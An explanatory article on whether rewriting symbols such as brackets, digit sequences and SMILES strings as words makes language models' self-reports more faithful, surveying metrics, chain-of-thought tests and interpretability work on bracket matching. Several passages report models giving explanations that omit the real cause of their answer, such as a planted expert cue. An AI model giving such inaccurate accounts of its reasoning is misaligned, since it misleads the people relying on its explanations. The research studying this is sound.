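# Does putting symbols and internal states into words make language models' self-reports more faithful?

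## What a faithful self-report is and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. If a user asks how it reached an answer, it will usually give an explanation. Such an explanation is a self-report, which is a statement in the model's output about how the model computed or decided something. People use self-reports to debug systems and to judge whether a recommendation rests on good reasons. Both uses assume that the report at least partly reflects the computation it describes.

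In one puzzle, a model sees a few strings of brackets, each paired with the brackets that would close it, and has to work out the ending of a new string. In *Speak It Out*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) rewrote the symbols as words, so that "[" became "open square bracket", and GPT-4 solved more of the puzzles. Suppose a user asks the model how it found an ending, and it replies that it closed the most recently opened bracket first and worked outwards. That method is sensible, but the model may not have used it. The researchers scored answers, so the improvement doesn't show whether the reply is true, or whether such replies are more often true when the puzzle is in words than when it is in symbols.

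### What happens before and after the answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of its network from the input to a prediction of the next token. During the pass, each layer transforms long lists of numbers called activations. The chosen token is then added to the text, and the next pass begins. If the model answers a bracket puzzle with a single token, all the work behind that answer happened in the activations, which a reader of the text cannot see.

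A model often writes out steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. It takes those steps as input, so they can influence the answer, but they may not. The model may have settled on an answer during its first pass and then produced steps that lead up to it.

An explanation that comes after the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer, since it cannot have influenced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that such an explanation comes from a separate computation, which starts from the text so far, including the answer. That computation might draw on whatever drove the decision, or it might equally reconstruct a likely story from the question and the answer, much as an outsider would.

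### Three meanings of "verbalise"

Researchers use "verbalise", which means to put into words, for three different operations. *Rewriting the input* changes what the model reads, as in the bracket puzzle. *Writing out reasoning steps* changes what the model does between question and answer, because each step becomes input for later passes. *Translating activations* uses a separate tool to turn the numbers inside the network into words. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this last sense. It estimates which vocabulary items an intermediate state makes the model more likely to write later, and describes the state with those items. This description is a measurement of the model, and it may well contradict the model's self-report.

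Evidence about one operation does not carry over to another. Rewriting the input is harder to evaluate because it may change the computation that the self-report is supposed to describe. The share of true reports can then rise either because the reports improved or because the computation moved closer to what the model would have said anyway.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for often conflating the two. In their example, a judge reads the explanation attached to a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

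Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that graders should not rely on correct answers provided by humans, because a wrong answer also has a faithful explanation, one that describes what went wrong. Finally, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model's process and so leaves out part of it.

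Plausibility might still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared GPT-4o's plausibility ratings with a faithfulness score based on intervening on activations, and found a positive correlation on two datasets. The paper cautions that the sample was small, and a user could not tell from such a correlation which individual explanations to believe.

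### Accuracy, match and discrimination

Let n stand for the notation of the input, either symbols or words. Three quantities need to stay apart:

- A(n), accuracy, is the share of answers that are correct.
- M(n), match, is the share of reports that agree with the computation that researchers measured.
- D(n), discrimination, is P(report names procedure X when the model used X) minus P(report names X when the model used another procedure).

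An invented example shows why M is not enough. A model can solve bracket puzzles by following the textbook procedure, which always works, or by copying the ending of the most similar example, which works 40 percent of the time. It always reports using the textbook procedure. It actually uses that procedure on 50 of 100 puzzles written in symbols, and on 70 when the same puzzles are written in words.

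| Invented case | Textbook procedure used | A | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims the textbook procedure, symbols | 50 of 100 | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Always claims the textbook procedure, words | 70 of 100 | 82% | 70% | 0 |
| Selective reporter, words | 70 of 100 | 82% | 66% | 0.4 |

Rewriting the input has raised accuracy by 12 points and match by 20. The model still gives the same report on every puzzle, so a user who reads one learns nothing about which procedure it used on that puzzle. Match rose because the model now uses the reported procedure more often. The selective reporter in the last row is a different invented model, which names the textbook procedure on 60 percent of the puzzles where it used it and on 20 percent of those where it did not. Its match is lower, at 66 percent, but its reports give some information about which procedure it used.

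The algebra is short. Let u be the share of puzzles on which the model uses X, h the probability that it names X when it used X, and f the probability that it names X when it did not. With only two procedures to choose from,

M = uh + (1 − u)(1 − f), and D = h − f.

If a new notation changes u and leaves h and f alone, M changes by (h + f − 1) times the change in u. For the model that always tells the same story, h and f are both 1, so every extra point of textbook use becomes an extra point of match. D does not move. (D does need both kinds of puzzle: if the model uses X every time, there is nothing to subtract.)

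Subtracting a baseline is common practice elsewhere. Eftekharizadeh measures the effect of suggesting an answer as the rate at which a model gives that answer with the suggestion minus the rate without it. The models gave the suggested answer on about 22 percent of questions even without the suggestion, so the raw rate would have overstated the effect.

A grader can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring the computation. If it marks a report as good whenever the report describes a correct method, the model that always claims the textbook procedure gets full marks in both notations, while a model that correctly says "I copied the ending of the second example" gets none. If the grader also withholds marks for wrong answers, the score will rise with accuracy even if the reports become no more faithful.

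A milder version of this mistake is to examine only the questions that the model got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured what it does to a score. They gave models arithmetic problems with several dependent operations, edited the problem's chain of steps, and checked whether the final answer changed to the value that the edit implied. A program worked out that value, so they could run the check on wrongly answered problems too. In their main run, 1,000 problems with the model GLM-5.3, the share of proper responses was 7.4 percentage points higher among correctly answered problems than among all problems. The size of the gap follows from an identity:

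gap = Cov(proper response, correct answer) / P(correct answer).

The gap disappears only if proper responses and correct answers are uncorrelated, as they trivially are when every answer is correct. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap in that run, so the filter partly selected for easier problems. This is a problem for comparing notations because, if words raise accuracy, a study that keeps only correct answers will compare one set of puzzles in symbols with a larger and probably harder set in words.

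### Faithful and grounded

Even a high D doesn't show that the computation caused the report. A model could use the textbook procedure on short strings and the copying trick on long ones, and separately learn to say "I matched the brackets" about short strings. Its reports would always be right and D would be 1, but the reports would depend only on the length of the string, with the computation playing no part in producing them.

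Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ask that a self-report be both faithful, meaning accurate, and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. They suggest calling a model a "correct confabulator" if its self-reports are faithful but not grounded. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, defines grounding as a counterfactual: if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. For example, a model's description of itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate but not grounded if the model gives it because of training, without inspecting its own architecture.

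To test for grounding, researchers have to change the model's computation while keeping the question fixed, and check whether the report changes to match. Lindsey adds that the computation must influence the report entirely within the network. A model that summarises its own chain of thought may describe its reasoning correctly, but it doesn't meet this condition because it needs only the written text.

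### Finding out what the model computed

M and D both depend on knowing what the model did. Researchers have a few ways to find out, but none is completely reliable.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations, such as the number of brackets still open. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ablation removes part of the computation. If the output changes, that part mattered, though perhaps only because the model needs it to write any sensible text. In patching, researchers replace some activations with the corresponding ones from another run, say one with a different string of brackets, and check whether the output shifts towards that run's output. However, any foreign activations might have disturbed the output.

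Eftekharizadeh shows that a seemingly strong result can be very misleading. He looked for a direction in a model's activations that encoded a suggested answer, and in his strongest case he recovered it almost perfectly (R² of 0.95). Intervening along that direction while the model explained itself had a clear effect. He then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled labels, which produced a direction that could not encode the suggestion. Intervening along this control direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. A comparison with random directions of matched geometry would have missed the problem. He therefore counts only the effect beyond that of a control that lacks the variable, and he reads a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that the explanation ignores the variable.

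Alternatively, researchers can create the ground truth themselves by training a model to follow a preference they chose, as Atkinson and his co-authors did, or by planting a cause in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to the prompt saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models he tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. Researchers can tell that these explanations left out a major cause without decoding activations, but behaviour alone cannot show whether the cue still influenced the explanations without appearing in them.

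### Testing written reasoning

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic tests of this kind and applies them to a model with 175 billion parameters.

One experiment cut off the model's chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the model already gave the answer it reached with the full chain, the remaining sentences did not change the answer. The chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions. How much the answers depended on the chain was a poor guide to how much the chain improved accuracy. On a logic test, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one percentage point,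 yet the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other task except algebra.

*Inserting an error.* One problem says that 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, and asks what percentage of the population own at least four. The model's original chain of thought multiplies the two and correctly gets 7.2 percent. Lanham and her co-authors changed 24 to 20 in that chain. The model continued from there to 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent instead of 7.2. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

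In one test, another model that had not seen the question paraphrased the reasoning steps. Accuracy barely dropped, which suggests that the exact phrasing was not carrying hidden information. Replacing the steps with rows of dots gave no gain over having no steps, so the extra length alone did not explain why the steps helped.

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt, checking that it changes the answer, and looking for any mention of it in the reasoning. The result depends on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Young in which three classification methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is larger than many effects one might hope to find from a change of notation. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*,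 also warn that failing to mention the hint does not by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful.

Each of these tests can catch particular failures, but passing them proves rather little. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined a simpler version of the truncation test, which only compares answers with and without a chain of thought. They found that weak models often gave the same answer both times because they favoured a particular letter. Once the researchers corrected for this habit, the score followed task accuracy closely (R² of 0.74, against 0.025 before), which suggests that it was largely measuring ability.

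Researchers have since checked the tests against chains whose faithfulness they could label. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed, and labelled 3,066 chains from ten models. Most of the metrics they tried performed close to chance. The best one for whole chains reached 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the comparison by Wang, He and their co-authors, truncation scored between about 0.51 and 0.72 with one model over five datasets, where 0.5 is again guessing. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports similarly weak results for inserted errors and paraphrasing on a logic dataset. Their agreement with its labels ranged from about 4 to 30 across four models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. If rewriting brackets as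 words raised one of these scores, it would therefore be hard to tell whether faithfulness had improved.

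## Brackets and number sequences rewritten as words

The bracket puzzles come from *Speak It Out*, in which Wang and colleagues proposed symbol-to-language conversion (S2L). They observed that training data contains far more ordinary prose than brackets, digits or chemical formulas, so models may understand symbols poorly. Describing the symbols in words might let a model use abilities it already has, without further training. They tested this on eight tasks with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OpenChat 7B, a much smaller open model. Two of the tasks, brackets and number sequences, consist of symbols alone, which makes it easier to see what the rewriting changed.

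### How the conversion works

S2L first turns the symbols into words. The model can do this itself. For the brackets, the researchers asked it to translate a list of eight symbols one by one, and it returned names such as "open square bracket". The words can also come from outside the model, such as from a few lines of code for digits and tables or a Unicode dictionary for emojis.

The words then go into the question, either in place of the symbols or beside them as an extra description. If they replace the symbols, the correct answer has to be in words too. The researchers replaced the brackets with their names because the names carry the same information. They kept both the symbols and the words where a description might contain mistakes or leave something out.

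*Leveraging Language-based Representations for Better Solving Symbol-related Problems with Large Language Models* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, shows the same bracket problem in symbols and in words. In symbols, a worked example pairs the input `[ ( )` with the output `]`, and the model has to give the output for `{ } <`. The answer is `>`, because the curly brackets match and only the angle bracket is still open. In words, the example pairs "open square bracket; open parenthesis; close parenthesis" with "close square bracket". The new input is "open curly bracket; close curly bracket; open angle bracket", and the answer is "close angle bracket".

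### Scores on the bracket puzzles

The task is named after the Dyck language, the set of correctly nested strings of brackets, here of four types. Each puzzle contained one to five worked examples, and the researchers asked 500 questions for each number of examples. They never told the model to close the brackets, so it had to infer this from the examples.

| Model | Notation | One example | Five examples | Average over one to five |
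|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | symbols | 60.0% | 92.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | words | 77.6% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | symbols | 65.0% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | words | 69.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| OpenChat 7B | symbols | 3.4% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| OpenChat 7B | words | 21.6% | 59.0% | 35.7% |

(The OpenChat figures for symbols are from the published version. The 2024 preprint gave an average of 5.3 percent.)

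Telling GPT-4 to think step by step did not help. With the input in symbols, it averaged 81.4 percent with that instruction and 82.5 percent without it. With the input in words, it averaged 91.7 percent with the instruction, so the improvement came from rewriting the input.

The words helped GPT-4 most when it had one example (a gain of 17.6 points) and least when it had five (6.4 points), although with five it had little room left to improve. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 4.6 points with one example and 15.8 with five.

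Solving a puzzle of this kind involves finding the rule and applying it. The example `[ ( )` → `]` fits the rule "close whatever is still open", but it also fits "give the partner of the first symbol", which would wrongly produce `}` for `{ } <`. Words like "open" and "close" practically name the task, so they may help a model choose the right rule. This would fit GPT-4's results, since further examples made up for much of the help the words had given. GPT-3.5 hardly improved in symbols after the second example but kept improving in words, so it may have needed help with applying the rule. These are guesses from the scores, but they matter for self-reports, because a true explanation of a newly solved puzzle would depend on whether the words helped the model find the rule or apply it.

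GPT-4 also named one pair of brackets differently from the rest, translating `<` and `>` as "less than" and "greater than". Wang and colleagues did not count this as a mistake and left it uncorrected, so GPT-4 worked on puzzles in which "less than" eventually had to be followed by "greater than". Its scores still rose. If GPT-4's explanation of an answer had then mentioned closing the open angle bracket, the explanation would have used a concept that was missing from the model's input.

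### Number sequences, and who does the counting

The number puzzles come from 1D-ARC, a set of simple visual puzzles on a single row of pixels, where digits represent colours. A coloured block moves one, two or three places to the right, and the model has to infer the move from three or four examples. In a two-place puzzle, the input 0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0 becomes 0,0,0,0,2,2,2,0.

The researchers compared two ways of putting the sequences into words. In one condition, the model described each sequence itself ("The sequence starts with two zeros, followed by …"), and its description appeared alongside the digits. In the other, a short program grouped and counted the digits, and its output replaced them ("Two 0, Three 2, Three 0").

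| Model | Digits only | Digits and the model's own description | Counts written by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 62.2% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 46.4% | 44.7% |
| OpenChat 7B | 32.2% | 40.3% | 33.3% |

GPT-4's own descriptions raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, or nine more correct answers out of 360 across six settings of 60 problems each. The program's counts produced 79 more. On the two-place puzzles with four examples, accuracy rose from 46.7 percent with digits to 96.7 percent with the counts.

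The program had already done the counting. A model given the digits must keep track of positions in a long row and write out a new row of the same length, while a model given the counts can add two to the first number and subtract two from the last, which turns "Two 0, Three 2, Three 0" into "Four 0, Three 2, One 0". Part of GPT-4's gain therefore comes from the program. A true self-report would have to reflect this, since "I counted the zeros" could be true of a model that saw the digits but would be false of one that received the counts.

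The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who did the counting, because the two conditions also differ in other ways. The program's output was short and uniform and stood alone, while the model's sentences varied in wording and came with the digits. The two weaker models did better with their own descriptions, which would be odd if only outside counting mattered. GPT-4 still solved only 48 to 60 percent of the three-place puzzles when it had the counts, although adding three is hardly more difficult than adding two. It may have done these sums only some of the time, or not at all.

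### Why the words may have helped

Wang and colleagues offer three explanations. For the number sequences, the words gave the exact counts, which language models are bad at extracting. For the brackets, the words made the pairing explicit, because "open square bracket" and "close square bracket" share most of their words, while `[` and `]` are two different characters. For emojis and abbreviations, the words often appeared near the answer in ordinary text, as "angry face" does near "anger".

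These are reasonable interpretations of the scores, but the researchers did not test them separately. The second doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-4 improved while using "less than" and "greater than", which contain neither "open" nor "close". One could test it by comparing invented bracket names that keep the pairing ("open blick" and "close blick") with familiar names that hide it. If the invented names worked just as well, familiarity would not be the reason.

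These gains are all in task performance. The researchers did not examine activations or ask the models how they found their answers, so their results give no value for M or D.

The three models are also old, and newer work on brackets has moved to harder problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has models decide whether a string with three types of brackets is properly nested. It creates some of the faulty strings by deleting one bracket, which leaves an odd number, while a properly nested string always has an even number. A model could therefore reject these strings by checking their length and then claim that it had matched the brackets. The paper presents evidence that the models did not use this shortcut, but scoring only their answers would not have revealed it.

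*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses up to 30 types of brackets, made up of the four usual pairs and 26 pairs of letters. The prompt includes instructions to behave as a stack machine, which adds each opening bracket to a pile and removes the top one when it closes, and to output only predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning before giving its predictions. If asked for its method afterward, such a model could repeat the prompt or summarize its written reasoning, neither of which requires access to its activations.

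In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), the model receives a written chain of thought about a bracket string and must find the first mistake. This tests whether the written steps follow the stack procedure correctly, not whether they are faithful. All three tasks present their strings as characters, so they don't show whether current models would still benefit from having the strings rewritten as words.

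### What a true report about brackets would describe

Grading a model's report about a bracket puzzle requires knowing which methods the model could have used. The textbook method uses a stack, but a network can get the same results in another way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hand-built algorithm from Yao and colleagues (2021) that uses only two layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

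Transformers move information between positions by means of attention. At each position, the network gives every position up to that point a weight and takes in a weighted average of the information there. The hand-built algorithm uses attention twice:

1. *Compute the depth.* The first layer gives all positions equal weight and counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position t the average is therefore the depth divided by t, where depth means the number of brackets still open. The network also has the position, so it can recover the depth, and it then gives each depth its own code.
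2. *Find the match.* The second layer looks for the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. This is the bracket that has to close next.

For the string `([{}])` this gives the following values.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First-layer average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
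| Bracket to close next | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `(` | none |

After the fourth symbol the depth is 2. The most recent opening bracket with depth 2 is the `[` at position 2, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. The algorithm does not keep a stack of open brackets.

Suppose a model that works like this reports, "I kept a stack of open brackets and closed the top one." The report is right about which bracket the model looked for but wrong about how it found it. Whether the report counts as faithful depends on how much detail is required, so a grader should decide that before reading any reports. Researchers could tell the two methods apart by changing the depth code at one position and leaving the brackets as they were. A model that matches by depth would then look for a different opening bracket, while one that keeps a stack without using depth would not.

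### What trained models do

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets. The models learned something similar to the hand-built algorithm. The first layer spread its attention widely and seemed to compute depth, and the second focused on the matching bracket. But the first layer also attended more to the start of the string, and its activations contained each bracket's type and position, neither of which it needs to compute depth. The researchers thought the models might be using another algorithm, perhaps alongside the hand-built one.

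They also tested how far a simplified account of such a model can be trusted. They cut the vectors that steer the second layer's attention down to four dimensions, and the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct. An explanation in words is a much cruder simplification. Researchers who check one against familiar puzzles can't assume it holds for other kinds of puzzles, let alone in another notation.

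The clearest evidence on what such models use comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention unit, or head, per layer. They focused on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening bracket, because these are difficult to predict, and the models got 98 to 100 percent right.

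A probe could read the nesting depth of the brackets from the models' activations, and in the basic model its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. But when the researchers removed the directions that the probe had found, accuracy on the harder versions of the task did not fall. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses depth, or that a report such as "I kept track of how deeply the brackets were nested" is true.

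They then blocked attention from the closing position to the one opening bracket that mattered. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection instead. So the models clearly depended on looking up the matching bracket. A patching experiment located this step. The researchers swapped an opening bracket for one of the wrong type, so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, and then restored activations from the original run at the closing position. This had essentially no effect before the second layer's attention step and repaired every prediction after it. (The perfect repair is less impressive than it sounds, since from that point on the network has only the restored activations to work with. The informative part is that nothing happened before.)

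Depth still plays a role. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the vectors that the network compares to compute attention. Attention to the matching bracket, which had been close to 1, then dropped by 0.78 to 0.89. The network therefore seems to use depth to find the bracket, but makes little use of it afterwards. This may explain the earlier result, because the researchers had fitted the probe to activations from the final block, where the lookup is already over. A careful report would be something like "I used the depth to find the bracket that was still open, and then closed it", and a grader who relied on the first ablation alone would have marked the mention of depth as false.

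Their evidence is limited to very small models, as they point out, and to tasks in which one earlier symbol determines the answer. These networks write only brackets and can't report anything about themselves. One extra training run, which differed only in its random starting point, produced a model that was about as accurate but did the lookup in the first layer. The researchers found something similar when they trained the same architecture on simple sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject. Blocking the connection from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models, and the fourth did part of the lookup in the first layer. It's encouraging that the same kind of lookup appears with words as well as brackets, but the models were trained separately, so the results don't show what happens inside one model when only the notation changes.

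### Why a single component can mislead

The attention patterns in the April 2026 models are unusually tidy. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many two-layer transformers on brackets and found that accurate models do not typically attend to the last open bracket in this way. Models with at least 97 percent accuracy had quite different patterns, several of which had no obvious structure.

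They also explain mathematically why this can happen. A closed pair of brackets should make no difference to what comes next. For one class of two-layer models, this only requires that the contributions of the two brackets cancel out. A model can meet this condition while spreading its attention evenly over the whole string and leaving the rest of the computation to later parts of the network. Someone who looked only at the model's attention would see no sign of bracket matching and might reject a true report.

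Wen and colleagues prove that one can approximate any transformer by removing parts of a larger random one, so inspecting a single component in isolation does not show what the whole network computes. Sharma and his co-authors avoided this problem when they blocked a connection, because they measured the effect on the complete model's output. But the proof does mean that the result of Sharma's experiment is a poor guide to what another model does, even one trained on the same strings.

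In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven pretrained language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on a simple coding task. The models had to complete a line such as `print(str(str(123` with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All seven were perfect when the answer was one or two, but the four GPT-2 models scored 0 percent when it was four.

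The researchers measured which answer each attention head and neuron favoured, and found no single procedure that the models used for the task. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads reached 70 percent accuracy on just one version of the task, six on two versions, and one on all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96 percent, so other components sometimes outweighed it. Increasing the influence of the reliable components raised accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent in some models.

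No short explanation of such an answer would be entirely true. "I counted the open parentheses" might accurately describe the one reliable head, but a description of the whole answer would be closer to "many unreliable guesses added up, and this one came out ahead". A real model may use both the textbook procedure and a copying trick at once, in varying proportions, so the invented case in which it uses only one of them is a simplification. The same report could then be more accurate for one puzzle than for another, and rewriting the input could change the proportions without adding or removing any component.

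### How new wording can change the computation

Tokenization gives a concrete reason to expect such a shift. In the models that Rai and colleagues studied, one to four closing parentheses in a row form a single token. A model that has to write three must therefore choose the whole group in one forward pass, and it rarely succeeds if it starts with a smaller group. Writing "close parenthesis; close parenthesis; close parenthesis" would take several passes. Before each one, the model could see how many it had already written and would only have to decide whether to add another.

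Rewriting the puzzles in words also changes the input. The token "open" or "close" could supply the +1 or −1 that the hand-built algorithm needs, whereas with symbols the network must have learned the direction of each bracket separately. The words "less than" and "greater than" in GPT-4's puzzles would not supply it. GPT-4 may have used a different algorithm for the puzzles in words, or it may have translated both versions into much the same internal form within a few layers. Because either is possible, researchers can't measure the computation once, in symbols, and grade the reports from both notations against it. They have to repeat the probes, ablations and patching for each notation.

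Unlike the wordings discussed so far, wording that sounds more natural may not describe the same string as the symbols. In *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?*, Volbach and Schlippe (2026) had five language models turn 120 formulas from six fields into text for reading aloud, and compared their output with reference versions that two experts had corrected. Parentheses and other grouping symbols were the largest source of differences in wording, at 24 to 38 percent depending on the condition. Where one version had "open parenthesis", the other often had "the quantity". "Open square bracket" sometimes corresponded to "the concentration of", and "open curly brace" to "the set of".

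A formula written in words can leave out where a group ends. "Two times the quantity a plus b over c" could mean 2(a + b)/c or 2(a + b/c). If a is 4 and b and c are both 2, the first is 6 and the second is 10. If a model answers 10 and explains that it divided b by c first, its report may be faithful. But if the original formula was 2(a + b)/c, the answer is still wrong, because the rewording had already changed the problem.

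Volbach and Schlippe warn that leaving out these markers can make the original formula harder to reconstruct, but they did not test this with listeners. Their score measures overlap with the reference wordings, so many of the differences are probably harmless. The bracket names in S2L avoid the problem because each symbol has its own name. The risk is greater with free descriptions, so the S2L researchers kept the digits beside the model's own sentences.

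Natural wording can also add information. In the more explanatory versions, E = mc² becomes a statement about energy, mass and the speed of light, none of which the letters spell out. This might well help a model answer a question about the formula, but it might also let the model explain its answer in terms of physics when it only recognized a famous equation.

### No direct test so far

No published study seems to give a model the same problems in symbols and in words and measure both how often its answers are correct and how faithfully it reports its method. The S2L experiments use both notations but include no self-reports. The work on bracket mechanisms measures the computation in detail, but in models that were not asked to explain themselves and mostly could not have.

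Wang and colleagues released their logs of the GPT models' responses, so someone could compare the reasoning GPT-4 wrote for each notation when told to work step by step. This would show whether the written steps lead to the answers, but not what GPT-4 computed, since outsiders have no access to its activations.

A 7-billion-parameter model looks like a better subject. Rai and colleagues were able to trace the influence of individual components in models of this size, and OpenChat, an openly available model of the same size, gained the most from words. Researchers could patch in activations from a puzzle with a different opening bracket, check that the answer changes to match, and then see whether the explanation changes too. They could run this test in symbols and again in words. They would need to keep the puzzles that the model gets wrong, since OpenChat fails about 95 percent of the puzzles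 in symbols.

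## Molecular strings rewritten as chemical names

Writing `[` as "open square bracket" adds nothing to its meaning, but a chemical name such as "chloroethane" may help a model because encyclopedias and safety sheets describe what the substance does under that name. If a model predicts a molecule's effects better when the prompt includes the molecule's name, it may be reading the structure more easily or recalling something about the substance, and a true self-report would differ between the two cases.

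### Two ways to write a molecule

Chemists often store molecules as SMILES strings, in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and "=" marks a double bond. The reader fills in the single bonds and hydrogen atoms. `CCCO` is a chain of three carbon atoms with an oxygen at the end. `C(C)Cl` and `CCCl` both describe the same molecule, two carbons and a chlorine, because the writer can start from any atom.

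IUPAC names follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. `C(C)Cl` is chloroethane, where "eth" means two carbons and "chloro" means chlorine. `CCCO` is propan-1-ol, where "prop" means three carbons, "ol" means a hydroxyl group (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached), and "1" gives the position of that group. The name therefore identifies the functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves.

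To illustrate how S2L turns molecules into words, Wang and colleagues wrongly give "Propionylo" as the formal name of `CCCO`. The nearest real term, propionyl, refers to a group with a double bond between carbon and oxygen, but `CCCO` has no "=", the symbol for a double bond. This example doesn't show how often wrong names reached the models. But if a prompt had included this name beside `CCCO`, GPT-4 might have reasoned about a double-bonded oxygen that the molecule lacks. An explanation that mentioned this oxygen could then be a faithful report of the model's reasoning, even though the chemistry was wrong.

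### GPT-4's scores with and without names

The chemistry questions came from ChemLLMBench, a benchmark introduced in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023). Wang and his co-authors used three sets of yes/no questions: whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain, whether it inhibits BACE (an enzyme some researchers target to treat Alzheimer's disease), and whether it is toxic. They sampled 500 molecules per set and reported averages over five repeats.

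The researchers left the SMILES string in the prompt and added words beside it. In one condition, the words were the model's own answer when asked what the string represents. For `C(C)Cl`, this was a sentence identifying chloroethane as a simple alkyl halide. In the other, the words were an IUPAC name from STOUT, a separate neural network that translates SMILES into names.

| What GPT-4 received | Blood-brain barrier, direct answer | Blood-brain barrier, step by step | BACE, direct answer | BACE, step by step |
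|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES only | 40.2% | 36.8% | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| SMILES and its own description | 53.0% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| SMILES and the translator's name | 58.8% | 64.0% | 48.4% | 51.2% |

When GPT-4 also had the translator's chemical name for a molecule, it gave 93 more correct answers per 500 on the blood-brain-barrier task. On BACE, the name added only one correct answer per 500, or four with step-by-step prompting, which is far too few to count as an effect with samples of this size. GPT-4's own descriptions did a little better on BACE, adding about five points. On the blood-brain-barrier task, step-by-step prompting lowered the score when GPT-4 had only the SMILES string and raised it when GPT-4 also had the translator's name. GPT-4 may have used the name in its written steps, but the scores alone can't show that.

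### What a score below 50 percent means

A coin would get about half of these questions right, so 40.2 percent looks odd. Wang and colleagues don't name the metric for the chemistry results, but all 54 scores they give are multiples of 0.2, as one would expect from accuracy over 500 questions. If so, GPT-4 was either leaning towards the wrong answer or giving replies that were neither yes nor no. (In another of their tasks, step-by-step prompting did produce more "neutral" replies to questions with only two permitted answers.)

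The balance between the two answers also affects how often guesses agree by chance. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, also used blood-brain-barrier questions and subtracted 56.7 percentage points to correct for chance agreement. Two random guessers who each give the more common answer with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the correction corresponds to p ≈ 0.68. If their random guesses follow the true shares of the two answers, the more common answer is correct for roughly 68% of the questions.

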